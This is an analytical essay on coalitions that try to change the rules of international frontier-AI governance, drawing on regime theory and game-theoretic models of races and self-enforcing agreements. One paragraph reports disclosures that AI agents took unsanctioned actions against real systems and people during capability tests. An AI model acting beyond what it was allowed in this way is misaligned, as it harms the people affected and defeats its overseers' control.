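# Coalitions that try to change the rules of international AI governance

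## What a regime is, and which rules frontier AI is developed under

International AI governance is the mix of laws, promises and meetings through which governments and companies try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Most participants accept the existing rules and try to do well under them. A company might lobby for a lenient reading of a standard, for example, or a government might bargain for more chips. Others form rule-changing coalitions, which are groups of states, firms or other actors that work together to change the rules themselves. Several have appeared since 2025 around frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training that produces them. Much of what governs frontier AI is not law, and very little of it is international law, so it is easy to misjudge what these coalitions face.

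### What a regime consists of

Political scientists call the rules of a field a regime, a term that covers more than treaties. Most later writers start from Stephen Krasner's definition in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982). He defines a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which the expectations of the actors in one field converge. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements or prohibitions. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing ways of making and carrying out collective choices.

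Civil aviation has all four in a single document, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), which governments negotiated in Chicago. The parties recognise the principle of sovereignty, which gives every state complete and exclusive authority over the airspace above its territory. The norms that follow from this principle are that an airline needs a country's permission to run a scheduled international service there, and that each country must apply its air regulations equally to foreign and domestic aircraft. Under the convention's narrower rules, an aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registered it, and other states must accept the certificate if the requirements behind it meet the international minimum. The procedure for setting technical standards is that a council of member states adopts them by a two-thirds vote,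 and they take effect unless a majority of all members register disapproval.

The parties also agreed on what happens after a breach. A state that cannot meet a standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization, the body the treaty created, which informs the other members. If an airline defies a final ruling in a dispute, the other members agree to close their airspace to it. A state in default loses its vote. These rules don't stop every violation, but pilots who cross borders know roughly what to expect in each country.

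### Change within a regime and change of regime

According to Krasner, when states alter rules or procedures but keep the principles and norms, the change is within the regime. When they abandon the principles or norms, they change the regime itself, or end it. The political scientist John Gerard Ruggie called the rules and procedures "instrumentalities" and the underlying principles and norms the "normative structure". In aviation, a stricter noise standard for engines would be a change within the regime, while treating the upper air as open to all, like the high seas, would be a change of regime. Even a new treaty can be a change within the regime. The Chicago convention replaced the Paris convention of 1919 among its parties and set up a new organisation, but it kept the principle of sovereignty over airspace.

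In practice, it can be hard to tell a change within a regime from a change of regime. Krasner's example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which its members revised in the 1970s to give poorer countries special treatment. Industrial governments described this as a temporary departure from the norm of equal treatment, and the United States insisted on a provision that countries would "graduate" out of it as they grew richer. Third World representatives saw the same clauses as the beginning of a regime built on redistribution. Krasner thought behaviour alone could not show who was right, because the answer depended on what the parties believed they had agreed. He also thought a regime could weaken without being replaced, as its parts became less consistent with each other or practice departed from the text.

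Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, offered a finer instrument, four dimensions along which a regime can change:

- **Strength** is the degree to which states comply, above all when their short-term interest pulls the other way.
- **Organizational form** runs from a bare promise to refrain from something up to a staffed body that settles disputes. It includes the question of who votes, and whether votes carry equal weight.
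- **Scope** is the range of issues that the regime covers.
- **Allocational mode** is the mechanism that distributes resources, which may be a market or a public authority.

A regime's strength and scope can change in opposite directions. In the 1970s, the trade regime weakened as states ignored some of its provisions, while a new set of codes widened its scope.

### The rules in force

The rules for frontier AI in late 2026 come from companies, single states, one regional union and a handful of international meetings.

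| Rules | Who made them | Whom they bind | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each developer | That developer, which can rewrite them | No penalty, unless a law attaches one |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | The European Union's legislature | Developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can require withdrawal of the model |
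| California's Senate Bill 53 | The state legislature | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the main duties on the largest firms | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| China's measures on generative AI | The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies | Firms that offer generative AI to the public in China | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
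| US export controls on AI chips | The Department of Commerce | Exporters, including many foreign firms that use US technology | Fines, prison, loss of export rights |
| Summit declarations | Governments and companies | Nobody in law | Nothing in law |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The UN General Assembly | No state or developer | Nothing, since they impose no duties on either |

In a company safety framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, and promises to have safeguards in place before its models pass stated thresholds. These frameworks supply many of the rules for frontier AI. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that the UN's scientific panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and judged governance to be largely voluntary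 and concentrated at the company level.

Governments may also press companies to drop their own commitments. Early in 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) reports that the US government then cut ties with Anthropic's products and designated the company a national security risk. The safeguards limited use rather than training, but the episode suggests that a company's own rules have little protection when no public rule supports them.

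California's Senate Bill 53 gives the frameworks some legal weight. The largest developers must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents, and the state can penalise a developer that breaks its published commitments. The developer still writes most of the content. There is no comparable federal statute. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes US policy as a mix of executive orders, voluntary disclosure and non-binding guidance. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

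The EU imposes the most extensive duties. The AI Act of 2024 defines general-purpose models as a class and sets stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. But the duties depend on a model being offered in Europe, so a model trained in California and never offered there is largely outside them.

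Few other governments have followed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. It covers provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement mostly has to wait for harm. The study is a working paper with data to 30 July 2026, and it deliberately excludes the United States and China. It also reports a doubt about the strongest measure it covers,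 the EU's AI Act. The analyst Anton Leicht holds that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

China's 2023 measures require some providers to pass a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public. They do not cover research and development that a firm does not offer to the public. US export controls restrict who may buy the advanced chips needed for training, but they set no general limit on the size of the model a lawful buyer may train. They are also one state's policy toward its rivals, not a norm that those rivals share.

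### Summits and the United Nations

The main meetings between governments have been a series of summits: Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. No summit text has created a legal duty. At Bletchley, both the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement. By New Delhi, the programme had expanded to cover almost every AI topic, and Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that attended, complained that such a fragmented discussion made it hard to build a broad coalition on any particular issue. Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global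 Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The United Nations offers wider membership but no more binding force. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly was able to adopt the resolution without a vote partly because the text limits what these bodies can do. Both are confined to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country, and deliver one summary report a year that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year and ends in a summary by its two chairs. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a non-negotiating format for comparing practice, not drafting treaties.

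On 1 July 2026 the panel published its preliminary report. It warned that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but that if they wait for conclusive proof they may miss the moment when rules could still help. In the United Nations (2026) announcement, co-chair Yoshua Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. Delegates discussed the report at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls the Dialogue the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part alongside companies and civil society. However, CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the chairs' summary counted delegations from 163 countries.

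Wide participation has not given the UN process authority. The United States objected to the way the UN chose the panel and said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Chatham House concedes that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with the groupings they lead, the US Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. It sees more promise in technical work among the remaining countries, such as shared terms and compatible incident reports. Under the resolution, however, the chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue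 continue.

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. The disclosures helped to put new rules on the agenda, and in the autumn several leaders called for new international institutions.

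### Permission as the default

None of these instruments sets an international limit on training, and no treaty caps the computing power of a training run, requires a licence before one begins, or names a capability that developers may not create. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024 and is legally binding on the states that join it. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, except where testing could interfere with those values.

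General international law does not fill the gap. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. On the usual reading, a state may do, and may let its companies do, whatever no rule forbids, though lawyers still argue about how far that reaches, particularly where one state's activity endangers others. Frontier training is therefore allowed by default, whereas a scheduled airline needs each country's consent before it flies there. Where consent for AI is sought at all, it comes from the country that hosts the developer or the market that buys the product. Few countries host developers. Two hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026).

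### Whether this is a regime at all

Whether frontier AI has a regime depends on the definition of the word, and Haggard and Simmons found that political scientists define it very differently. For Donald Puchala and Raymond Hopkins, a regime exists wherever behaviour is regular. Frontier AI clearly has a regime by that definition, since leading developers test their models before release and publish similar documents about the results. Haggard and Simmons thought the definition close to circular, because any habit then implies a norm. Under a much stricter definition, only multilateral agreements by which states regulate their own conduct in a field count as regimes, and frontier training has none.

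Krasner's definition falls between these, and AI meets it only in part. He required some sense of obligation that outlasts a calculation of short-term interest. The restraints that the two sides observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, did not count because they rested on calculations that could change with interest and power. A safety framework that its author can loosen when a competitor pulls ahead looks similar. Haggard and Simmons raised a similar objection to the "oil regime" that some scholars saw between 1945 and 1970. It consisted of the market behaviour of a few interdependent firms, the national rules of the producing countries and occasional intervention by the United States. They doubted that calling it a regime explained anything that American power and interests did not. Their description would largely fit AI, with AI developers in place of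 the oil companies. Susan Strange, the sharpest critic in Krasner's volume, thought that all regimes were like this and would break down when bargaining power shifted or states saw their interests differently.

But Oran Young, whom Haggard and Simmons quote, argues that a free market is also a regime, because it needs rules about who owns and may use what. Permission to train is an arrangement of this kind. States protect the developer's property and trade secrets, enforce its contracts and, subject to export controls, let computing power go to whoever can pay. Of the four dimensions, the allocational mode is therefore the market.

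The most useful concept here is probably the "regime complex", a term Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced in 2004, in work on plant genetic resources, for a set of institutions that overlap within one field without any of them ranking above the rest. Robert Keohane and Victor later applied it to climate change and placed it on a scale between a single comprehensive regime and a set of unconnected arrangements. Frontier AI is closer to the unconnected end. Camelli and de Mooij give a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives in November 2025, and 118 countries outside the existing international ones. But the most important rules do overlap. A large US developer that sells in Europe must follow both California and EU law, which apply above different computing thresholds and, as Schwab and colleagues point out, define the harms to be reported differently, and no body exists to reconcile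 them.

On this view, a coalition can change a lot in AI governance without changing the regime. It could lower a threshold, shorten the deadline for incident reports, or get several governments to accept the same safety test, and developers would still not need permission to train a model. The regime would change if states came to hold that a frontier training run is a legitimate concern of every country it might endanger, and that a developer must therefore get permission before starting one.

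## Changing the rules and winning under them

Governments and companies often share chips, markets or research to do better under the existing rules, without wanting to change them. Krasner's *Structural Conflict* (1985), a book on what poorer countries demanded of richer ones in the 1970s, distinguishes relational power, the ability to affect outcomes or the behaviour of others within a given regime, from meta-power, the ability to change the rules of the game. Krasner also separates having meta-power from trying to exercise it, in a passage that Guzzini's *Structural power* (1993) quotes in full. For example, a small state that proposes an AI treaty is trying to change the rules even if every larger state ignores the proposal.

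Guzzini explains what meta-power adds with an example from the political scientist David Baldwin. A robber's gun is a strong threat to most people but a weak one to someone who no longer wants to live. How much power a resource gives depends on the situation, so an actor can get stronger by collecting more of the resource that counts or by changing the situation so that something else counts. A developer short of chips can buy more, or it can campaign for a rule that nobody may train a large model without strong evidence of safety. Under that rule, a rival with many chips but little evidence would lose much of its lead.

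The same actor may accept the rules in one field and fight them in another. Du Plessis (1998), reviewing Krasner's book in *The Changing Position of the State and State Power in Global Affairs*, gives the example of transport. Developing countries were content with the rules of civil aviation, which encouraged national airlines. But they wanted new rules for shipping, where industrial countries owned most of the world's fleet and the regime discouraged national carriers. Classifying demands therefore makes more sense than classifying countries.

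### A test for demands

A demand is an attempt to change the rules if it would change the rules, the decision makers or the membership for everyone in the field, and it is competition if it would only get the actor a better result under the existing arrangements.

Suppose a government cannot buy enough advanced chips because of US export controls. If it asks Washington for a larger allowance, it is competing under the existing rules. If it proposes that an international body decide who may buy chips, it wants to change who decides. If such a body already exists and the government wants every buying country to have a seat on it, it wants to change the body's membership.

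A coalition is trying to change the rules whether it wants a small change, such as a lower computing threshold for safety tests, or a large one, such as compulsory licences for training. "Everyone" includes the actor that makes the demand, and a small game shows why that matters.

### The race in numbers

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race towards more capable AI or hold back. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to A, then to B, and higher is better. Each column is a separate game with its own rules.

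| Choices | Present rules | Penalty of 2 on any racer | Penalty of 2 on B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 4, 0 |
| A restrains, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Under the present rules, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

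Now suppose that both sides accept inspectors who can reliably detect racing and a penalty of 2 for it. If B restrains, A gets 2 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the other side does. Without the penalty, racing was worth exactly 1 more than restraint in both cases, so any certain penalty above 1 would be enough. If the inspectors miss some violations, the expected penalty must still exceed 1, so with a penalty of 2 they must catch a racer more than half the time.

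A developer competes by picking its best move in the first column, whereas a coalition changes the rules by getting everyone to play in the second. Although the one-sided penalty in the last column is new, its effect is that A wins the old race, because B does best to restrain and A does best to race, which gives A 4 and B 0.

Two developers can sometimes reach mutual restraint without any new rule. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, summarises an earlier school of "cooperation theorists", who pointed out that states usually meet again and can retaliate against a breach. If A breaks off mutual restraint, it gets 4 instead of 3 in that round. If both then race, A gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Let *d* be the value of the next round relative to the present one. The later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which at least equals the immediate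 gain of 1 if *d* is a third or more, and restraint can then hold. But each side has to be able to see what the other is doing, and there has to be a next round. If the first developer to reach some capability wins for good, the threat of retaliation does little to deter a breach.

The numbers are also an assumption about what the players want. Someone who thinks a reckless developer would endanger itself as well might give the lone racer 2 instead of 4, even without a penalty. Each side would then prefer to restrain itself if it could be sure the other would too, and inspections alone might be enough. Much of the disagreement about whether a treaty needs harsh penalties is about which numbers are right. Having more players also makes the problem harder.

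### Balancing, revisionism and two kinds of bargaining

Political scientists speak of balancing when states arm themselves or form alliances because another state is becoming too strong. A balancing coalition can last for decades and have a large staff, but it aims to change which states are strong rather than the rules they compete under. For example, two countries that merge their AI programmes to catch up with the leader are balancing.

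Revisionism is harder to separate from rule-changing. The term is common in discussions of power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski founded. Greve and Levy, who ask whether China fits the theory, summarise it as holding that a major war is most likely when a rising and dissatisfied challenger approaches parity with the leading state. But a state can be dissatisfied with its rank, with the rules, or with both. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power*, object to placing states on a single scale from supporting the status quo to overhauling the whole system, which hides the difference between wanting another military balance and wanting another order. They call a state that wants only a better position "positionalist" and one that wants only different arrangements "reformist". Members of a rule-changing coalition may be reformists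 with no prospect of overtaking anyone, and the leading state may be one of them.

A government may also choose the forum in which it expects to win. For example, it can sometimes take a trade complaint against a neighbour either to the World Trade Organization or to a panel under a regional agreement. The existing rules allow this choice, and the same rules will govern the next dispute. Moving the negotiation of the rules themselves to another forum, by contrast, is one way for states to get new rules.

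Bargaining over compliance starts once the parties have settled the rules. A developer that asks a regulator for more time or a smaller fine accepts the duty and argues about its own case. Fearon similarly separates choosing an agreement from enforcing it, but he also describes a case in between. A state may threaten to stop cooperating unless its partners adjust an existing deal, as rich countries did when they threatened each other with trade wars in the years before he wrote. The state is trying to change the rules if the new terms would apply to all parties, and competing under the existing rules if it wants an exemption for itself. If a regulator eventually excuses every developer, the text of the law stays the same, but the regime loses what Haggard and Simmons call strength.

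### Four hard cases

In 2026, several analysts suggested that middle powers, countries other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight, should combine their resources. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, and buy advanced chips jointly, while each keeps control over how it uses the results. They would still depend on others. For example, Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and would remain exposed to US jurisdiction. Pooling is meant to give these countries enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also wants small groups of countries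 to bargain collectively, using the parts of the supply chain they hold.

A coalition of this kind would add a stronger competitor to the race and leave the rules for training as they are. The Brookings plan for binding, reciprocal public procurement comes closer to a rule change because members would take on new obligations to each other, but it would impose none on anyone else. The coalition would become a rule-changing one if its members later used their bargaining power to demand limits on training that also bound their own developers.

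Rules set by others may constrain even a coalition without such plans. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative. Under the draft, a country that signs the initiative's declaration cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States. The immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover independent projects by middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it did, the United States would change the terms of membership in its own group and might stop a coalition that was not trying to change any rules.

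The United States often revises its chip export controls, so they look like an obvious example of rule-changing. In 2025, it required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and later reversed the decision. Brookings reports that it also claims authority over some chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology. Liu adds that the United States used the same kind of rule to cut China off from chip-design software.

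But the controls hold back foreign developers but not American ones, so they resemble the penalty on B alone. In June 2026, the government did hurt an American developer when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the restriction. Even this order limited who could use the models, not whether a company could build them. The United States is therefore using rules to compete. It would be trying to change the rules of frontier AI if it sold chips only on safety conditions that its own developers also had to meet.

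**EU rules that firms follow worldwide.** The duties the EU imposes apply to both European and foreign developers, so the EU has clearly changed the rules within its own market. Its effect elsewhere is less clear, but a company may find it cheaper to follow EU law everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how large US technology companies behave, but it regards regulation without independent capability as only a way of managing dependence.

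Outside Europe, the company complies by choice and can stop when its costs change. Krasner's standard requires a sense of obligation, so by that standard the rules there change only when other governments adopt the duty or companies come to expect it of one another.

The worldwide effect may be unintentional. Guzzini discusses a comparable case. After reunification, Germany's central bank raised interest rates to control inflation at home, which helped set off speculative attacks on the British pound and the Italian lira in September 1992. Germany had great power over its neighbours, but the bank was not trying to give Europe new monetary rules. Similarly, if the EU writes a law only to protect Europeans, it is not trying to govern training in California, even if a Californian company finds it convenient to comply everywhere.

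**A developer that lobbies for a standard it already meets.** Suppose a developer lets outside experts test its models before release and lobbies for a law that would require every developer to do the same. It has a selfish reason to do this, because its rivals would have to pay for testing that it already pays for. In the game, a developer that restrains while its rival races gets 0 and the rival gets 4. If a general penalty then leads the rival to restrain, both get 3. The developer that was already restraining gains the most, but it is still trying to change the rules, because the law would also stop it from dropping the tests when money ran short.

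The wording of such a law matters because a standard can apply to everyone on paper but be so expensive to meet that only the largest firms can afford it, or it can require a method that one company has patented. It would still be a new rule, but in practice it would be close to a penalty on B alone. A useful check is whether the company would support a version of the standard that it does not yet meet.

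### Is every rule change a move for advantage?

If a company can gain so much from a general rule, perhaps changing the rules is only another way of competing. Krasner himself made much of this argument in a 1991 article on global communications, subtitled "Life on the Pareto Frontier". He criticised scholars who saw international institutions mainly as a remedy for failures to cooperate. The Pareto frontier is the set of arrangements from which no party can gain unless another loses. Krasner argued that states may all want to reach it and still fight over which point to choose, and that power decides the outcome. States formed no regime for radio broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was unequal and they disagreed about basic principles. They created one for the radio spectrum, where no state could settle the question alone, but its principles and rules changed as national power changed.

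The race game leaves out this problem because it contains only one good agreement. Suppose there are two, one worth 3.5 to A and 2.5 to B, and the other worth 2.5 to A and 3.5 to B. Both are far better than an open race, but each side will hold out for the one it prefers. Fearon thinks that almost every attempt at international cooperation begins with a choice of this kind, and that two-by-two games represent it badly. He also found that long time horizons make an agreement easier to enforce but give states a reason to bargain harder and delay, because each will be bound by the terms for longer.

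Guzzini reaches a related conclusion from the theory of power. He treats meta-power as an indirect form of the same power that states use when they bargain, because control over the rules is one more resource. In his view, the concept extends the older analysis of power.

Susan Strange's deeper objection is that control over formal rules is only one part of what she called structural power, the ability to shape the structures of security, production, finance and knowledge within which everyone else has to operate. When the Soviet Union bought grain, for example, it accepted a way of trading that American markets had established, although no treaty required it to. *Wake Up, Krasner! The World has Changed* (Strange, 1994) also argues that scholars must analyse all the groups that matter in the world economy, not just states. If she is right, a coalition could win a treaty on AI and change little,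 because the owners of the data centres would still decide how AI work is done. Strange also counted the ability to keep an issue off the agenda as a form of power. A government that prevents any discussion of training limits never has to demand a new rule, so a test based on demands will miss what may be the most effective use of power in the field.

These objections show that the distinction between changing the rules and winning under them cannot measure motives, since rule-changers are often selfish. The distinction also doesn't show who holds power, so it has to be used alongside Strange's question about structures. But the two kinds of success still lead to different outcomes. If A wins the race under the present rules, it gets 4 and B gets 0. If both accept the general penalty, each goes from 1 to 3. Krasner accepted that such gains are possible. Keohane (2010) points out in *Stephen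 Krasner* that Krasner conceded in the 1991 article that his argument was logically consistent with the theory he criticised. States can move to an arrangement that is better for all of them and still disagree over their shares.

General rules can also outlast the advantage they gave the states that wrote them. Keohane recalls Krasner's comparison of power and regimes to two tectonic plates. States create a regime that fits the distribution of power, power then shifts while the regime stays much the same, and the tension grows until there is a sudden break. In the meantime, the regime may affect what states want and what they can do. The history of the 1970s supports this. Du Plessis reports that the equality of sovereign states and the open membership of the United Nations allowed developing countries, when they acted together, to influence and sometimes determine the international agenda.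 An advantage in a single dispute would not have given them this influence. The United States still recognised these institutions but could no longer fully control what they discussed.

The game also shows why a powerful actor might refuse a rule that would leave everyone better off than an open race. A gets 4 if it can impose a penalty on B alone, but only 3 under a general penalty. A has a selfish reason to accept the general penalty only if it doubts that it can hold B back for long.

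## When a coalition can form and hold together

No authority above states can impose the general penalty that ended the two-player race, so states would have to create it themselves. Each state would benefit from the new rule whether or not it had contributed. An actor that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself is a free rider.

The economist Mancur Olson made free riding central to the study of groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups usually fail to act on a common interest, because contributing is a substantial burden for each member and barely changes the outcome. Many earlier writers had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson allowed for exceptions when one member gains so much from the common good that it will provide it alone, or when the group has what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties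 that depend on whether the individual member contributes.

### Ten states

Suppose ten equal states each decide whether to hold back from training more powerful AI. A state that holds back loses 3.5 in growth or military advantage. It also makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every state, including itself.

| States that restrain | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
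| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

A state is 2.5 better off if it does not restrain itself, whatever the others do, because it saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 that its own restraint would have brought it. If every state reasons this way, each gets 0 instead of the 6.5 it would get if they all restrained themselves.

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, analysed choices of this kind for groups of any size. His first example is ice hockey players, who went without helmets because the other players did. One of them told *Newsweek* that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling defined *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by showing restraint even if nobody else does. In the ten-state example *k* is four, because each restraining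 state loses 0.5 when there are three of them and gains 0.5 when there are four. The members of such a group may resent the free riders, who do better still, but they are better off than if nobody had shown restraint.

The advantage of staying out is always 2.5 here, but Schelling showed that it can grow or shrink as more people join. In an AI race it might well grow, because the last state outside the agreement could have the whole market for the most capable models to itself.

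### Why the coalition stops at four

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining.

To apply this test to the ten states, we assume that a coalition's members do whatever is best for them as a group, and reconsider whenever a state joins or leaves. Three members would not restrain, because each act of restraint would give them a combined benefit of 3 but take 3.5 from the state that restrains. With a fourth member the combined benefit rises to 4, so all four restrain. If one of them left, the other three would stop restraining and the departing state's net benefit would fall from 0.5 to 0, so each member stays.

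A fifth member would raise each member's payoff to 1.5, but it would soon leave, because the other four would still find restraint worthwhile and it would get 4 as an outsider. The same is true of any larger coalition, because the remaining members would continue to restrain themselves after one departure. The only self-enforcing coalition that practises restraint has four members, who get 0.5 each while the six outsiders get 4 each. Together the ten states get 26, out of a possible 65.

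*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to disease control, describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick. The coalition does more when a country joins (the carrot) and less when one leaves (the stick). In the ten-state example, the stick deters members from leaving only when the coalition has four members, because a single departure then ends the restraint.

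Even the coalition of four may never form. Ten states could form it in 210 different ways, and every state would rather be one of the six outsiders, so each has a reason to wait for others to join first.

Repeated play helps less with ten states than it did with two developers. All ten could threaten to abandon restraint permanently if any state cheats. But after one state cheats, the other nine still get 5.5 each if they continue to show restraint and nothing if they carry out the threat, so the cheater can expect them to continue.

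Barrett's models suggested that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share a problem. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, uses the term "small coalition paradox" for the general result that coalitions without penalties on outsiders tend to be either small or shallow. In his simplest version, countries choose how far to cut emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last. The stable coalitions have only two or three members. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and their average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

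### Waiting until enough others have joined

A minimum participation clause delays a treaty's obligations until a stated number or share of states has joined. If the ten states set the number at four, no state risks being the only one to restrain itself and losing 2.5. This reassures states that want to restrain themselves but fear doing so alone.

A clause set at ten gives the tenth state a reason to join only if that state does not expect the other nine to sign a new treaty without it. Once nine have joined, the tenth gets 6.5 if it joins and 0 if it refuses and the nine do nothing more. But the nine could sign a new treaty and get 5.5 each. The holdout would then get 9, which is more than the 6.5 it would get by joining.

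The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 percent on average. It could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concludes that these thresholds did little to change behaviour. After the United States stayed out, Canada and Japan made their ratification conditional on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. The emissions threshold probably gave them more bargaining power, because without the United States the treaty needed most of the other large emitters.

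European governments had no more success with conditional offers. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. At Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15 percent if the others did the same, and settled for 8 percent.

### Making it costly to stay outside

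Now suppose that a coalition already exists and can shut outsiders out of something they value, such as its markets, which leaves each outsider 3 worse off. Joining would otherwise leave a state 2.5 worse off, so a state is now 0.5 better off joining than staying out. With four members, an outsider gets 4 − 3 = 1 and would get 1.5 as the fifth member. With nine members, the last outsider gets 6 and would get 6.5 by joining. Every state joins and gets 6.5, and the members never have to exclude anyone. The exclusion is a selective incentive in Olson's sense.

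This depends on the coalition being large enough. If each member can impose a penalty of only 0.5 on an outsider, four members can impose a penalty of 2, and no other state joins. Six members can impose a penalty of 3, and the other four states join. Barrett observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, in which each country wants to take part if enough others do. A minimum participation clause is more useful here than on its own. If the minimum is six, the clause delays the treaty until the penalty is large enough to bring in the rest.

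Nordhaus proposed a climate club on this principle. Members would put a minimum price on carbon dioxide, for example $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions, using economic data for 2011, and looked for clubs whose membership no group of regions would want to change.

Without a tariff, no region joined the club at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 percent to get over 90 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same, so above some carbon price, paying the tariff is cheaper than joining.

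In the model, the penalty makes a large difference for the United States. If the price is $25 and the other high-income countries have joined, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out when there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off joining when the tariff is 4 percent.

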